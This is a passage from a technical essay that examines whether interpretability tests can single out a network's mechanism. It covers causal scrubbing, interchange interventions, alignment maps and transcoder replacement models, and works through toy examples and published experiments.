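But the appendix says that one could also replace the function with a lookup table, a list of inputs with their outputs. If the network makes no errors, so that the loss is always 0, one could even replace f with the constant 0. According to the appendix, causal scrubbing is meant to check a given interpretation, not to rule out non-mechanistic ones.

The two absolute-value networks, A = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) and B = 2·ReLU(x) − x, are extensionally equal, so the rule lets us rewrite B as A and then test the description "it adds the positive part of x to the positive part of −x". The description passes, although B doesn't work that way. So causal scrubbing can't distinguish A from B if rewrites are unrestricted.

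Copying, merging and splitting nodes are less of a problem, because the new graph still contains the network's own activations, whole or in parts. The limits of acceptable rewriting are hard to define exactly, because a network has no single correct division into nodes and attention heads may not be the natural units. *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, an earlier draft of the work by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, calls the freedom to rewrite "one of the biggest theoretical problems with this approach". The examples below keep each network's own graph.

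### Adding four digits in 24 orders

In *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues (2023) tested the method on small graphs they built themselves, so they knew the right answer. They distinguish extensional from intensional equivalence, and give quicksort and mergesort as an example of algorithms that are only extensionally equivalent.

Their first graph adds four random digits in a fixed order:

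((x0 + x1) + x2) + x3.

For [4, 9, 6, 1], the model adds the digits from left to right, computing 13, then 19, then 20. The 24 hypotheses cover every order in which the digits could be added, and the loss is the mean squared error. The right hypothesis had a scrubbed loss of 0, and shuffling the labels gave a loss of 68.2.

In theory the second number should be 66. A random digit from 0 to 9 has a variance of (10² − 1)/12 = 8.25, so the sum of four has a variance of 33. Shuffling compares a sum T with the sum T′ of an unrelated input, and since both have the same mean,

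E[(T − T′)²] = Var(T) + Var(T′) = 33 + 33 = 66.

Scheurer and colleagues report using 10,000 draws for their resampling. An average over that many independent draws would have a standard error of about 0.9, so a result of 68.2 is a little high but not implausible.

Swapping x0 and x1 in the hypothesis made no difference, because x0 + x1 and x1 + x0 are the same number. Other changes of order increased the loss, and the more of the computation a hypothesis got wrong, the higher its loss was. For example, under the hypothesis ((x3 + x2) + x1) + x0, the graph's first sum represents x3 + x2. This is 7 for both [4, 9, 6, 1] and [0, 2, 3, 4], so causal scrubbing may replace the first sum for [4, 9, 6, 1] with the one from [0, 2, 3, 4]. But the graph's first sum is really x0 + x1, so the replacement lowers it from 13 to 2 and the output from 20 to 9.

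We can calculate the damage if we resample only the first sum and leave the rest of the graph alone:

| Digits in the first sum, according to the hypothesis | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| x0 and x1 | 0 |
| One of x0 and x1, and one of x2 and x3 | 24.75 |
| x2 and x3 | 33 |

In the last row, the new first sum is unrelated to the old one, so the error is the difference between two independent sums of two digits. In the middle row, the hypothesis has one digit right, so the new sum still carries some information about the old one. The full method also resamples the later steps, which changes the numbers.

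### Comparing two reciprocals

The second graph takes two digits from 1 to 9 and checks whether 1/x0 is less than 1/x1. The hypothesis has a single node, which checks whether x0 is greater than x1. For positive numbers the two tests always give the same result, and the scrubbed loss was 0.

Scheurer and colleagues call the hypothesis technically correct, because it describes only what this part of the graph computes as a whole. But a reader could easily take it to mean that the graph compares x0 with x1 directly, when the graph calculates two reciprocals first. They found this mistake easy to make in practice when a task has an "obvious" algorithm.

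The two tests agree only when the numbers have the same sign. If x0·x1 is positive, multiplying both sides of 1/x0 < 1/x1 by it gives x1 < x0, which is the hypothesis. If x0·x1 is negative, the inequality reverses and the result is x1 > x0. For example, with x0 = −2 and x1 = 3, the graph returns "true" because −0.5 is less than 0.33, but −2 is not greater than 3.

Causal scrubbing would detect the difference if the dataset contained such pairs. If we drew both numbers evenly from −9 to 9, leaving out 0, the permitted exchanges would change the answer about half the time, no better than shuffling the labels. If the dataset contains only positive digits, the test can't distinguish the two. Scheurer and colleagues conclude that an interpretation should reassure us no more than the most malicious implementation compatible with it would.

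### Quicksort and mergesort

Scheurer and colleagues concluded from the second experiment that causal scrubbing can't distinguish extensionally equivalent hypotheses. Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop the method, replied that this isn't true in general. If a single node of the hypothesis stands for a whole sorting function, the test can't show which algorithm the network uses. But if the hypothesis divides quicksort into several nodes and the network actually uses mergesort, scrubbing should damage the network's performance.

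Suppose a network sorts four numbers by mergesort. One node holds the first two numbers in order, another holds the last two, and the output merges them. For [3, 1, 4, 2], the nodes hold [1, 3] and [2, 4]. Quicksort would start by collecting the numbers smaller than the first one, here 1 and 2. If a hypothesis assigns this collection to the first node, causal scrubbing lets us replace the node's value with the one it has on [3, 2, 1, 4], where the numbers smaller than the first are also 1 and 2. But the node holds [2, 3] on that list, so the network returns [2, 2, 3, 4].

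The digit experiment supports Shlegeris. All 24 orders are strictly extensionally equivalent, since every order gives the same total, although Scheurer and colleagues describe only some of them that way. If the test could not distinguish extensionally equivalent hypotheses, all 24 would have had a loss of 0. Only the two orders that start with x0 and x1 and add x2 next have the same intermediate sums as the graph. The test is intensional in that it distinguishes hypotheses by the values of the nodes they name, but it is extensional inside each node, where only the node's output matters.

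How much the test can show therefore depends on how specific the hypothesis is about which intermediate states exist and what each computes. Scheurer and colleagues want evaluations to include some measure of this specificity, and the loss alone is a poor one. In the study of induction heads, Chan and colleagues had a hypothesis that recovered 91% of the loss, but it left several heads in the first layer unscrubbed, so they moved to a more specific one that recovered 86%. This was a sensible trade, but they made it by judgement, without a settled way to reward specificity.

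### The same information, a different operation

Naming more intermediate steps doesn't always help. Suppose we divide the hypothesis about reciprocals into three nodes, for x0, x1 and the comparison, and match the first two with the nodes that hold 1/x0 and 1/x1. Two inputs have the same x0 exactly when they have the same 1/x0, and likewise for x1. Every permitted exchange therefore leaves the reciprocals unchanged, and the loss on positive digits is still 0.

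The method tests only whether the network can tolerate exchanges between inputs that share a particular value. *Causal scrubbing* acknowledges that this is a weaker claim than saying a node holds that value. The method also can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the dataset, because they group the inputs in the same way.

The absolute-value networks show how much this leaves open. Let the domain be the whole numbers from −5 to 5, and suppose we apply the description of A to B, matching B's linear unit l = x with the positive part of −x. This positive part is 0 at both x = 3 and x = 5, so we may write l = 5 into the run on x = 3. B then returns 2·3 − 5 = 1 instead of 3, and the description fails. (On a domain of only 3 and −3 it would pass, because no two inputs share a value and there is nothing to exchange.)

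We now apply the description of B, "double the positive part of x and subtract x", to A, matching A's unit g = ReLU(−x) with x itself. Only identical inputs have the same x, so no exchange can change g. The other unit, h, is ReLU(x) in both networks, so its permitted exchanges change nothing either. A therefore always returns |x|, and the description passes with a loss of 0, although A neither doubles nor subtracts anything.

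An interchange intervention reveals the error. When h is set to 3 at x = −3, A returns 6, but the description predicts 9, which is B's result. Tests of causal abstraction include exchanges like this one, which change the values in the hypothesis. Causal scrubbing makes only exchanges that leave those values unchanged, so it can't detect wrong predictions about what happens when they change. In the extreme case, a hypothesis in which every node passes on the whole input never fails, because it allows no exchanges between different inputs.

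In another respect, causal scrubbing is stricter than interventions on the original graph. It computes each path to the output separately, so it can mix more inputs in a single run, and this may reveal a fault that those interventions would not.

### Errors that cancel

The hypotheses above at least compute the right function. Scheurer and colleagues also found false hypotheses that pass the test even though they give different outputs from the network. In one example, each input is a list of digits followed by either 1 or −1, with equal probability, and the task is to add everything up. The graph does this but wrongly adds 2, so its absolute error is always 2. According to the false hypothesis, the last element doesn't matter, and causal scrubbing therefore takes it from a random input:

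| Last element | How often | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 50% | 2 |
| Changes from 1 to −1 | 25% | 0 |
| Changes from −1 to 1 | 25% | 4 |

The average error is still 2, compared with 6.0 for shuffled labels, so the hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss. This can happen only if the network makes mistakes, since an exchange can't improve a network whose loss is already 0 on every input.

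Scheurer and colleagues recommend looking at the loss on individual examples. That works here because the error on a single run changes by 0, 2 or 2 in the three rows of the table, an average of 1. Chan and colleagues compared averages because some of what a network does is noise, and comparing individual examples would require explaining the noise too, even for a randomly initialised network that does nothing interesting. That is a fair defence if the aim is to explain why a network performs well on average, but a weaker one if the aim is to find out whether the network uses the last element, which this one plainly does.

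Another remedy is to look for the permitted exchanges that make a hypothesis look worst. Shlegeris suggested that this amounts to letting an adversary make the hypothesis more specific, which *Causal scrubbing* had already proposed. The adversary adds structure that the hypothesis left out, and exchanges must then respect both the old structure and the new. Chan and colleagues describe a case in which an induction head adds 10 to the score of the right answer, an inhibitory head subtracts 3, and other components add 3. A hypothesis that includes only the induction head correctly predicts a score of 10, because the other effects cancel. If an adversary adds the inhibitory head, the prediction falls to 7, which no longer matches the score and shows that the hypothesis left something out.

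The same remedy fails on the sum with the wrong offset. The error there is 2 plus the change in the last element, which is never negative. An adversary can group the inputs as finely as it likes, but drawing at random within the groups doesn't change the average of the last element, so the average error remains 2. To expose the hypothesis, we have to choose the replacement deliberately. If we always write 1, the error is 4 for lists that end in −1 and 2 for the others, an average of 3. The two versions of the worst case are therefore different tests. The deliberate one is harsher, but a maximum may be a poorer measure of how wrong a hypothesis is.

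False hypotheses can also make a network look much better than it is. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* describes a model that must guess one bit of a number it can't compute. In easy mode, a right guess earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1. In hard mode, a right guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 20. The model guesses in easy mode and outputs "I don't know" in hard mode, for 0 points, so it averages 0.25. Suppose we wrongly hypothesize that the model gives the correct answer in hard mode. Half of the hard cases then receive their output from an easy case where the model's guess matches the hard case's correct answer, and each earns 10 points. The average score rises to about 2.6 because the exchanges select outputs using the correct answer, which the model can't compute.

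Causal scrubbing can miss parts of a network that cancel out, even when each example is checked individually. In the network y = x1 + p + q, where p carries x2 and q carries −x2, suppose the hypothesis is that only x1 matters. By default, causal scrubbing takes p and q from the same random input. If that input has x2 = 10, then p is 10 and q is −10, so the output is still x1. The same cancellation happens for any x2, so the hypothesis passes on every example. If p and q came from separate inputs, with x2 equal to 10 and 3, the output would be x1 + 7 and the hypothesis would fail. The appendix describes both as reasonable experiments that test slightly different hypotheses. Here, the first tests whether p and q matter as a pair, and the second tests whether they matter separately. In this network, they matter only separately.

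An adversary could point out p and q within the network's own graph. But if the researcher had already rewritten the network as y = x1, the two nodes would no longer exist in the graph under test. The appendix has no general method for combining hypotheses whose graphs are extensionally equal but structurally incompatible. It credits much of the adversarial approach to the Alignment Research Center, which had worked on this problem for some time without solving it.

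## Do causal tests single out one mechanism?

A description can get every output right and still fail an interchange intervention, as B's description does when we apply it to network A. But several descriptions that contradict one another may pass the same test, either because the inputs vary too little or because the experimenter can choose which part of the network stands for each variable.

### Two inputs that are always equal

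The forum post *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* describes a causal model with inputs X1 and X2, intermediate variables X3 and X4, and output X5. In a version that fits the post's formulas, X3 copies X1, X4 copies X2, and X5 copies X3, so the output depends on X1 but not on X2. The author then considers only the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1), where X1 and X2 are equal.

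The proposed explanation is a chain of three variables, Y1, Y2 and Y3, each of which passes its value to the next. The chain is a good description if Y1 stands for X1. But the author lets Y1 stand for X2, with the translation

τ(x1, x2, x3, x4, x5) = (x2, x3, x5).

Setting Y2 corresponds to setting X3, so there are six runs on which the translated values have to match the chain's:

| Input | Intervention | X1 to X5 | Translated | Chain |
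|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | none | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| (0, 0) | X3 and Y2 set to 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| (0, 0) | X3 and Y2 set to 1 | 0, 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| (1, 1) | none | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| (1, 1) | X3 and Y2 set to 0 | 1, 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| (1, 1) | X3 and Y2 set to 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

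The last two columns agree in every row, so the chain passes, even though it wrongly attributes to X2 what X1 does. The input (1, 0) would reveal the mistake. The model's values on that input are 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, which translate to 0, 1, 1, while the chain starts from 0 and returns 0, 0, 0.

The chain gets the intensional properties wrong, which is why it makes a bad prediction for (1, 0). One could object that (1, 0) isn't in the domain, and that the chain is a valid abstraction as long as the inputs are equal. The author answers that mechanistic interpretability aims to understand the intensional properties of algorithms and use them to predict extensional ones. For example, someone who finds that a network adds its two inputs can predict its output for any new pair.

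One commenter argued that the domain problem is general, because for any abstraction that holds on a finite set of inputs, one can build another underlying model that behaves identically on those inputs and differently on one more. The author agreed and found this unsurprising, since no method can guarantee how a model will behave on untested inputs without further assumptions. The puzzle was meant to show that an abstraction can misrepresent the mechanism even on the inputs it covers. Another commenter wanted to keep explanations that hold only on a narrow range of inputs, because models do learn mechanisms that work almost always and fail on contrived examples. This commenter said such an explanation should state the condition under which it holds, in this case "X1 = X2". The author replied that the condition would make the chain's predictions correct without making the chain a good mechanistic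 explanation.

The chain is wrong about the link from Y1 to Y2, which none of the six runs tests. Testing it would require changing X2 while leaving X1 alone. If we set X2 to 1 on the input (0, 0), X3 and X5 stay at 0, but the chain with Y1 = 1 returns 1. This intervention alone would refute the chain, but it amounts to running the input (0, 1), which the domain excludes. By the extensional definition, the output on this domain doesn't depend on X1 either, because the only permitted inputs, (0, 0) and (1, 1), differ in both places.

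A footnote in the post lets readers treat X1 and X2 as a single node. On that reading, the chain correctly shows that a value shared by both inputs reaches the output, since on this domain a map that computes Y1 from X2 is the same function as one that computes it from X1. The label "Y1 is X2" adds the false claim. So the author is right that the labelled explanation gets the mechanism wrong, and the commenter is right that stating the domain prevents wrong predictions. Stating the domain also shows readers which links in the explanation nobody has been able to test.

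### Several circuits for one function

The puzzle arises only on a restricted domain, but a network can have more than one explanation even when every input is allowed. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work which found that several algorithms can align with the same network, and that one algorithm can align with different parts of it.

In the six-node Boolean circuit from Hadad and colleagues, v1 alone gives the right output. Nodes v2 and v3 both carry x1, v4 and v5 both carry the XOR of the two inputs, and v6 is always 0, so it makes no difference. There are 64 ways to keep some nodes and set the rest to 0. To reproduce the circuit's output, a selection that includes v1 must keep both or neither of v2 and v3, and both or neither of v4 and v5. A selection without v1 must keep exactly one node from each pair. There are 8 working selections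 of each kind, so 16 of the 64 give the right output on all four inputs. Five of these contain no smaller selection that works: v1 alone, and the four combinations of v2 or v3 with v4 or v5.

Several descriptions of the same computation can all be valid if they differ in their level of detail. Geiger and colleagues mention stochastic gradient descent, a learning algorithm that programmers can implement in many ways. The Adam algorithm specifies a schedule for updating the parameters, and a particular implementation of Adam adds further detail. A single program can fit all three descriptions. The five small subcircuits, however, are incompatible if each is taken to be the whole mechanism. For example, flipping v2 should change the output if v2 and v4 produce it, but not if v1 alone does.

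In this circuit, interventions on the intact network refute all five claims, because flipping any of the six nodes flips the output. But all five pass a test that only removes nodes and checks the remaining output. So the number of explanations that survive depends on the test as well as the network.

Even after choosing a circuit, a researcher has to say what each node computes. Consider a network for XOR with the units

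h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1),

and the output y = h1 − 2·h2, where a positive y counts as 1. On binary inputs, h1 is positive when at least one input is 1, and h2 is positive only when both are. One description of the last step is "return 1 if h1 is on and h2 is off". Another is "return 1 if exactly one of h1 and h2 is on". They agree on all four inputs, because h2 is never on when h1 is off. An interchange intervention can create that situation. If we take h2 = 1 from the input (1, 1) and write it into the run on (0, 0), y is −2, which counts as 0. The first description predicts this and the second doesn't.

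But we could also say that h1 counts the ones among the inputs, since its value is 0, 1 or 2. This description also passes every interchange intervention, and it only adds detail to the first description. Causal tests can therefore rule out some interpretations of a node and still leave others that differ only in detail, which nobody needs to choose between.

### Intervening on the XOR subcircuits

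The series "Which Circuit is it?", posted by the account unruly abstractions, starts from the non-uniqueness of explanations. After behavioural tests failed to separate subcircuits 34 and 44 of a small tanh network, the experimenters tried interventions. Because a subcircuit is part of the full network, they matched an intervention on a node in the network with one on the same node in the subcircuit. *Poking and editing the circuits* warns that this matching is natural but may still be wrong.

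The experimenters intervened either on nodes that the network and the subcircuit share or on nodes that only the network has, using either values from the normal range or much larger ones. The subcircuit's output should change as the network's does when they intervene on a shared node, and the network's output should hardly change when they intervene on a node that only the network has.

| Nodes | Values | Result |
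|---|---|---|
| Shared | Normal | 34 follows the network slightly better than 44 |
| Shared | Extreme | Most subcircuits pass |
| Excluded | Normal | Both 34 and 44 pass |
| Excluded | Extreme | All subcircuits fail |

Subcircuit 34 did better on average across the four tests, but the gap was small, so the experimenters were not fully convinced. The next entry, *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, turns to counterfactuals and treats the whole subcircuit as a single component.

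Only the first row helps to choose between the two candidates. The second doesn't because tanh is nearly flat at extreme values, which hides the difference that the test is supposed to find. Suppose a later neuron receives a shared node's value plus a contribution of 0.5 from a node that the subcircuit lacks. If the shared value is 0.2, the neuron's activation is tanh(0.7) = 0.60 in the network and tanh(0.2) = 0.20 in the subcircuit. If the experimenter sets the shared value to 5, both activations round to 1.00.

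The last row has a similar weakness. If an excluded node has any route to the output, setting it to a large enough value will often change the answer, so it's not surprising that every subcircuit fails. By the definition of intensional dependence, the output depends on the excluded nodes relative to a wide set of values, but hardly at all relative to the values they normally take.

The experimenters generalize from the last row that parts of a network outside a circuit can still affect the behavior the circuit is meant to explain. They give the hypothetical example of a computing error outside a language model's refusal circuit that changes what the model refuses. They also cite evidence that rounding differences between hardware setups can shift a reasoning model's accuracy by up to 9%. The toy experiment only partly supports this worry, because rounding errors are tiny and the excluded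 nodes mattered at extreme values, not at normal ones.

### Five assumptions and any algorithm

In the XOR experiment, the experimenters knew which node of the subcircuit corresponded to which node of the network. Usually they have to find the correspondence, and individual neurons may not be the right units, as in the network that stored its two inputs in rotated form.

Sutter and colleagues ask how much a causal test can show if the alignment map can be any invertible function that treats each layer separately. To intervene, the experimenter uses the map to translate a layer's activations into new coordinates, replaces the coordinate that stands for a variable with its value from another input, and translates the result back. The rest of the network then runs as usual.

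They prove that under five assumptions, any algorithm is an abstraction of any network in this sense:

- The inputs are countable, which means that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of all finite texts and of all images of a given size.
- No layer loses information about the input, so different inputs always lead to different activations.
- In every layer, each possible answer is within reach. Some setting of the activations makes the network give that answer, with no tie.
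- The network is large enough to give every variable of the algorithm its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron left over in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The algorithm must also solve the task, since an abstraction has to match the network on ordinary runs. The theorem covers interchange interventions, including those that take a value from a run that was itself altered, but not interventions that write arbitrary numbers into the network.

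Sutter and colleagues argue that the assumptions are roughly true in practice. They prove that, ignoring rounding error, a transformer with random weights keeps all inputs distinct with probability 1. ReLU units can destroy information about negative numbers, but the researchers saw no two inputs produce the same internal state in the small networks they tested. Some language models may be unable to produce certain words from any state, which would violate the third assumption, but Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that this is rare.

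### How the proof works

For example, a tiny network receives two bits, stores them in its hidden layer as (h1, h2) = (x1, x2), and returns 1 if h1 is greater than 0.5. It therefore copies x1 and ignores x2. A candidate explanation is a needlessly indirect algorithm that computes u = x1 XOR x2 and then returns u XOR x2. This algorithm solves the same task, since its output is always x1.

We number the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) from 1 to 4. The alignment map translates the hidden state for input number k into the pair (k, k). The first coordinate stands for u. We can read u from it because k identifies the input, and u is 1 for inputs 2 and 3 and 0 for inputs 1 and 4. The second coordinate is the spare one, and it records the input.

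Now the base is (1, 0) and the source is (1, 1). The intervention replaces the first coordinate of (3, 3) with that of (4, 4), which gives (4, 3). In the algorithm, u is now 0 and x2 in the base is 0, so the output should be 0. No input produces (4, 3), so we can let the map translate it back into any hidden state not already assigned to another pair. We choose (0.1, 0.43). Since 0.1 is less than 0.5, the network returns 0, as the algorithm requires.

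There are 16 ways to pair a base with a source. In 4 of them, the base and source are the same and nothing changes. For each of the other 12, we look up what the algorithm would return and choose an unused state where h1 is 0.1 or 0.9 to match. The roundabout algorithm then passes every interchange intervention, even though the network never computes an XOR and its output doesn't depend on x2.

The general proof works through a network layer by layer in the same way. On ordinary runs, the map encodes the run's complete history in every coordinate. This is possible because there are only countably many runs, while a coordinate can take uncountably many real values. Each coordinate then contains enough information to recover the variable assigned to it. When an intervention mixes coordinates from different runs, the map sends the mixture to a state that yields the desired answer. There are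 always enough such states. Because networks are continuous, any state that clearly favours an answer lies in a region of uncountably many states that give the same answer.

The experimenter can thus build the algorithm's predictions into the map. An unrestricted map does not change what the network computes, but it lets the experimenter choose which activations count as a combination that no input produces. Passing the test then shows that the outputs are right and that the layers retain information about the input, but it shows almost nothing about which of the many algorithms for the task the network uses.

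### The experiments

A map that exists in theory might be impossible to find, so Sutter and colleagues trained alignment maps using distributed alignment search. This technique fixes how many coordinates stand for each variable, then adjusts the map until the network's outputs under intervention match the algorithm's.

The researchers compared three kinds of map. The simplest leaves the neurons as they are and assigns each variable the best ones found by a search. Linear maps can rotate or reflect a layer's activations. Non-linear maps are neural networks that can run backwards as well as forwards, and adding layers makes them more complex.

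The first task was to compare two pairs of objects, with each object encoded as four numbers. A small network with hidden layers of 16 neurons learned it with over 99% accuracy. One candidate algorithm compares the objects within each pair and then compares the results. Another computes only the first pair's comparison as a separate step. As in previous work, linear maps gave much lower interchange intervention accuracy in the third layer than in earlier ones for both algorithms. Researchers might take this difference to show where the network stores the comparisons. With non-linear maps, interchange intervention accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, so the difference disappeared. The most complex maps also scored over 80% on an untrained network with random weights.

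A third algorithm, which starts by copying the first object into an intermediate variable, stayed at around 50% with every kind of map. That is no better than guessing on a yes-or-no task, although the theorem suggests a perfect map should be possible. Sutter and colleagues found signs that the network does retain the first object, and they attribute the failure to the limited capacity of their maps. The "any algorithm" claim is about which maps exist, and training doesn't always find them.

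The second task was indirect-object identification, with Pythia language models of 31 million to 410 million parameters. The algorithm chooses the answer using one intermediate variable, which records whether the two names recur in the same or reverse order. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task, yet the non-linear maps aligned the algorithm perfectly with randomly initialised models of every size. For the small models, the alignment was worse after training than before. The researchers suspect that late in training these models' states become too similar in direction for the map to extract the necessary information.

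In the largest of these models, accuracy on the task began to rise around training step 3,000. Eight-layer maps achieved nearly perfect alignment at every step, including at random initialization. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect alignment only later in training. Linear maps came close to perfect alignment only in the fully trained model, and their scores rose roughly alongside the model's performance.

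An algorithm can align with a model that can't do the task, even though the theorem assumes that the model can, because the score measures the model's outputs under intervention. The map can produce the right output when the base and source differ, but when they are the same it changes nothing and the model gives its own, often wrong, answer. A score of 100% on interventions therefore establishes an abstraction only if the model also gives the right outputs without intervention.

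### Restricting the map to linear functions

The obvious response is to forbid complicated maps. Sutter and colleagues note that the problem in their theorem doesn't arise for linear maps, and that researchers who have reason to expect linear encodings may do well to use them. Another argument for linear maps is that an ordinary neuron starts by taking a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations, so anything a linear map can extract is available to the next layer in one step.

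Linear maps still allow more than one might expect. Network A returns h + g and network B returns 2h − l. In B, subtracting l from h gives

h − l = ReLU(x) − x = ReLU(−x),

which is exactly A's unit g. The map from (h, l) to (h, h − l) is linear and reversible, and under it A's description fits B perfectly. To set h to 0 at x = 3 while keeping h − l at 0, we now have to set l to 0 as well, and B returns 0, just as A does. Earlier, with l left at 3, it returned −3. The intensional difference between the two networks depends on whether we treat l or h − l as the thing that stays fixed.

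The experiments used only orthogonal linear maps, which preserve lengths and right angles. These maps do distinguish A from B. When x is negative, only l varies in B, so an orthogonal coordinate for the positive part of x would have to lie along h alone. But each unit of h counts twice in B's output and only once in A's description.

It's not clear, though, why right angles should matter. The directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but if we rescale the first neuron by a factor of 10, which hardly changes the mechanism, they become (10, 1) and (10, −1), which are not perpendicular.

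Tests that use orthogonal maps can also fail to show where a step takes place. Suppose a hidden layer holds x1 and x2, and the output is their sum. One description is that the network carries both numbers through the hidden layer and adds them at the end. Another is that the hidden layer already contains the sum s = x1 + x2, along with the difference x1 − x2, and the network reads out s. Take (2, 3) as the base and (10, 4) as the source. If we replace x1 with its source value, the network returns 10 + 3 = 13, as the first description predicts. If we rotate the layer by 45° and replace s with its source value while keeping the difference at −1, the activations become 6.5 and 7.5, and the network returns 14, as the second description predicts. Both descriptions pass every such test, although the first places the addition after the hidden layer and the second places it before.

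A linear restriction may also exclude mechanisms that networks have. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix, and that some recurrent networks use non-linear encodings. Some of this evidence may fit a looser sense of linearity, in which a feature can occupy several dimensions as long as features can be added and scaled. But a test that assumes linear encodings can't show whether encodings are linear. One could compare the results of different kinds of map, and linear scores do track the model's performance, which seems to favour linear encodings. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they can't justify it formally. Their linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that even linear maps can learn part of the task.

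### Generalisation and comparison with chance

Another response is to require that the map work on inputs it wasn't trained on. The map in the proof is an extreme case of overfitting, because constructing it requires knowing in advance what every intervention should produce. In an experiment on indirect-object identification, Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with entirely different names. Its accuracy on the new sentences was low.

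This is the most promising of their results for anyone who wants to keep causal tests, because it lets them reject a map for memorising particular cases without assuming anything about how networks encode information. But the standard for generalisation has to be demanding. In the main experiments, the non-linear maps succeeded on held-out test examples even when the network was random, and those examples came from the same distribution as the training data. Anyone who relies on generalisation must therefore decide how different the new inputs should be, which is again the problem of choosing a domain.

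Researchers faced similar questions with probes, small models trained to predict a variable from a network's activations. A powerful enough probe can learn the variable by itself, in which case its success reveals little about the network. Proposed remedies include checking how well the probe can memorise arbitrary labels, reporting its accuracy together with its complexity, and measuring how short a description of it can be. Sutter and colleagues don't think this debate was ever resolved, and expect the same trade-off between accuracy and complexity for alignment maps.

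One can also treat an explanation as a statistical estimate that might have scored well by chance. One should then repeat the search for an alignment on a network with random weights and count only the improvement over that baseline. By this standard, an eight-layer map's perfect score on the largest Pythia model doesn't count, because the random version of the model scored the same. Linear maps do better because their scores rose with training. For the smallest trained models, the improvement is negative. The comparison helps avoid attributing to a network what the map has done, but it can't show which of two descriptions is right when both beat the baseline.

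### Two circuits that translate into each other

Geiger and colleagues' two circuits for comparing pairs create difficulties for all of these responses. The first circuit has a gate for each pair, B1 and B2. The second has a node D1 for the first pair and a node D2 that computes the whole answer. We can still recover the values of B1 and B2 from the second circuit, because B1 equals D1, and B2 is 1 exactly when D1 and D2 are equal.

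If D1 and D2 belong to the same layer, this rule is the kind of alignment map that Sutter and colleagues allow. Suppose the input is (1, 1, 1, 0), where only the first pair matches. Then D1 is 1 and D2 is 0, so B2 is 0. To set B1 to 0 and keep B2 at 0, we write 0 into D1 and 1 into D2. The output becomes 1, as it does in the first circuit when neither pair matches.

The first circuit thus passes every interchange intervention on the second. The map that makes this possible is a single short rule that works for all 16 inputs, so requiring generalisation or moderately penalising complexity would not exclude it. Without the map, we would instead say that D1 is idle in the second circuit and D2 alone determines the output.

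A linear restriction excludes the map, because no weighted sum of D1 and D2, even with a constant added, is 1 when they are equal and 0 when they differ. One can defend this verdict by saying that the map makes a comparison between those nodes that the circuit never makes. But the rotation in the example with x1 and x2 performs an addition, and the linear restriction allows it. Both maps turn a layer that could hold the finished answer into one that holds the values needed to compute it, or the reverse, but only the rotation does so with a sum.

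The mechanical argument for linear maps is that the next layer can take a weighted sum in one step. This assumes ordinary neurons. Bilinear layers multiply two weighted sums. If we write 1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch, B2 is D1 · D2, which a bilinear layer can also compute in one step. For a network built from bilinear layers, the same argument would therefore allow the map that it rules out for ordinary neurons.

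## Does a replacement model that matches the outputs share the mechanism?

Instead of looking for an alignment map, researchers can train a second, more readable network to do the work of part of the original network, and then explain the second one. They call the result a replacement model. Because they chose its structure, they can trace every step from its input to its output. But the explanation applies to the original network only if the replacement model is mechanistically faithful, meaning that it produces the same outputs as the original and computes them in the same way.

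### How a transcoder works

Each layer of a transformer contains attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which is a row of neurons with input and output weights. Every component adds its output to the residual stream, a list of numbers at each position in the text, which later layers take as input. Many MLP neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. A common explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over several neurons.

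A transcoder replaces one MLP. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) describes it as an approximation of the MLP's output by a sparse combination of features. In the basic version,

z = ReLU(W_enc·x + b_enc), ŷ = W_dec·z + b_dec,

where x is the input to the MLP and ŷ is the transcoder's estimate of the MLP's output. Each entry of z is the activation of one feature. A row of W_enc determines what that feature responds to, and a column of W_dec determines what it adds to the output. The number of features can be very large. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses transcoders with 163,840 features each, and notes that training can take billions of tokens (words or parts of words).

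During training, the language model stays fixed while an optimiser adjusts the transcoder to reduce

‖MLP(x) − ŷ‖² + λ · (size of z).

The first term penalises errors in the output, and the second penalises feature activity, so only a few features are active on any one input. In the 2024 paper, λ controls the trade-off between sparsity and "faithfulness", which there means how closely the outputs match. This is a much weaker property than mechanistic faithfulness.

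This objective depends on the MLP only through its outputs. If two MLPs gave the same output for every input, any transcoder would have the same loss on both, and the same training run would produce the same transcoder. By Abramsky's test, the objective is an extensional function of the MLP, so it can't be used to distinguish network A from network B. The sparsity term doesn't change this, because it depends on the transcoder's activations, not the MLP's.

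Researchers often judge the finished replacement model by its outputs too. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) used transcoders to study language models of four sizes, and checked how often the replacement's most probable next token matched the original's. For the smallest model, the two matched on 98.7% of tokens. The paper concludes that a poor replacement is not why it found no "extractive" circuit at that size. That conclusion needs a further assumption, because a replacement could predict the same token as the original without using the same circuit.

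### A memorised data point

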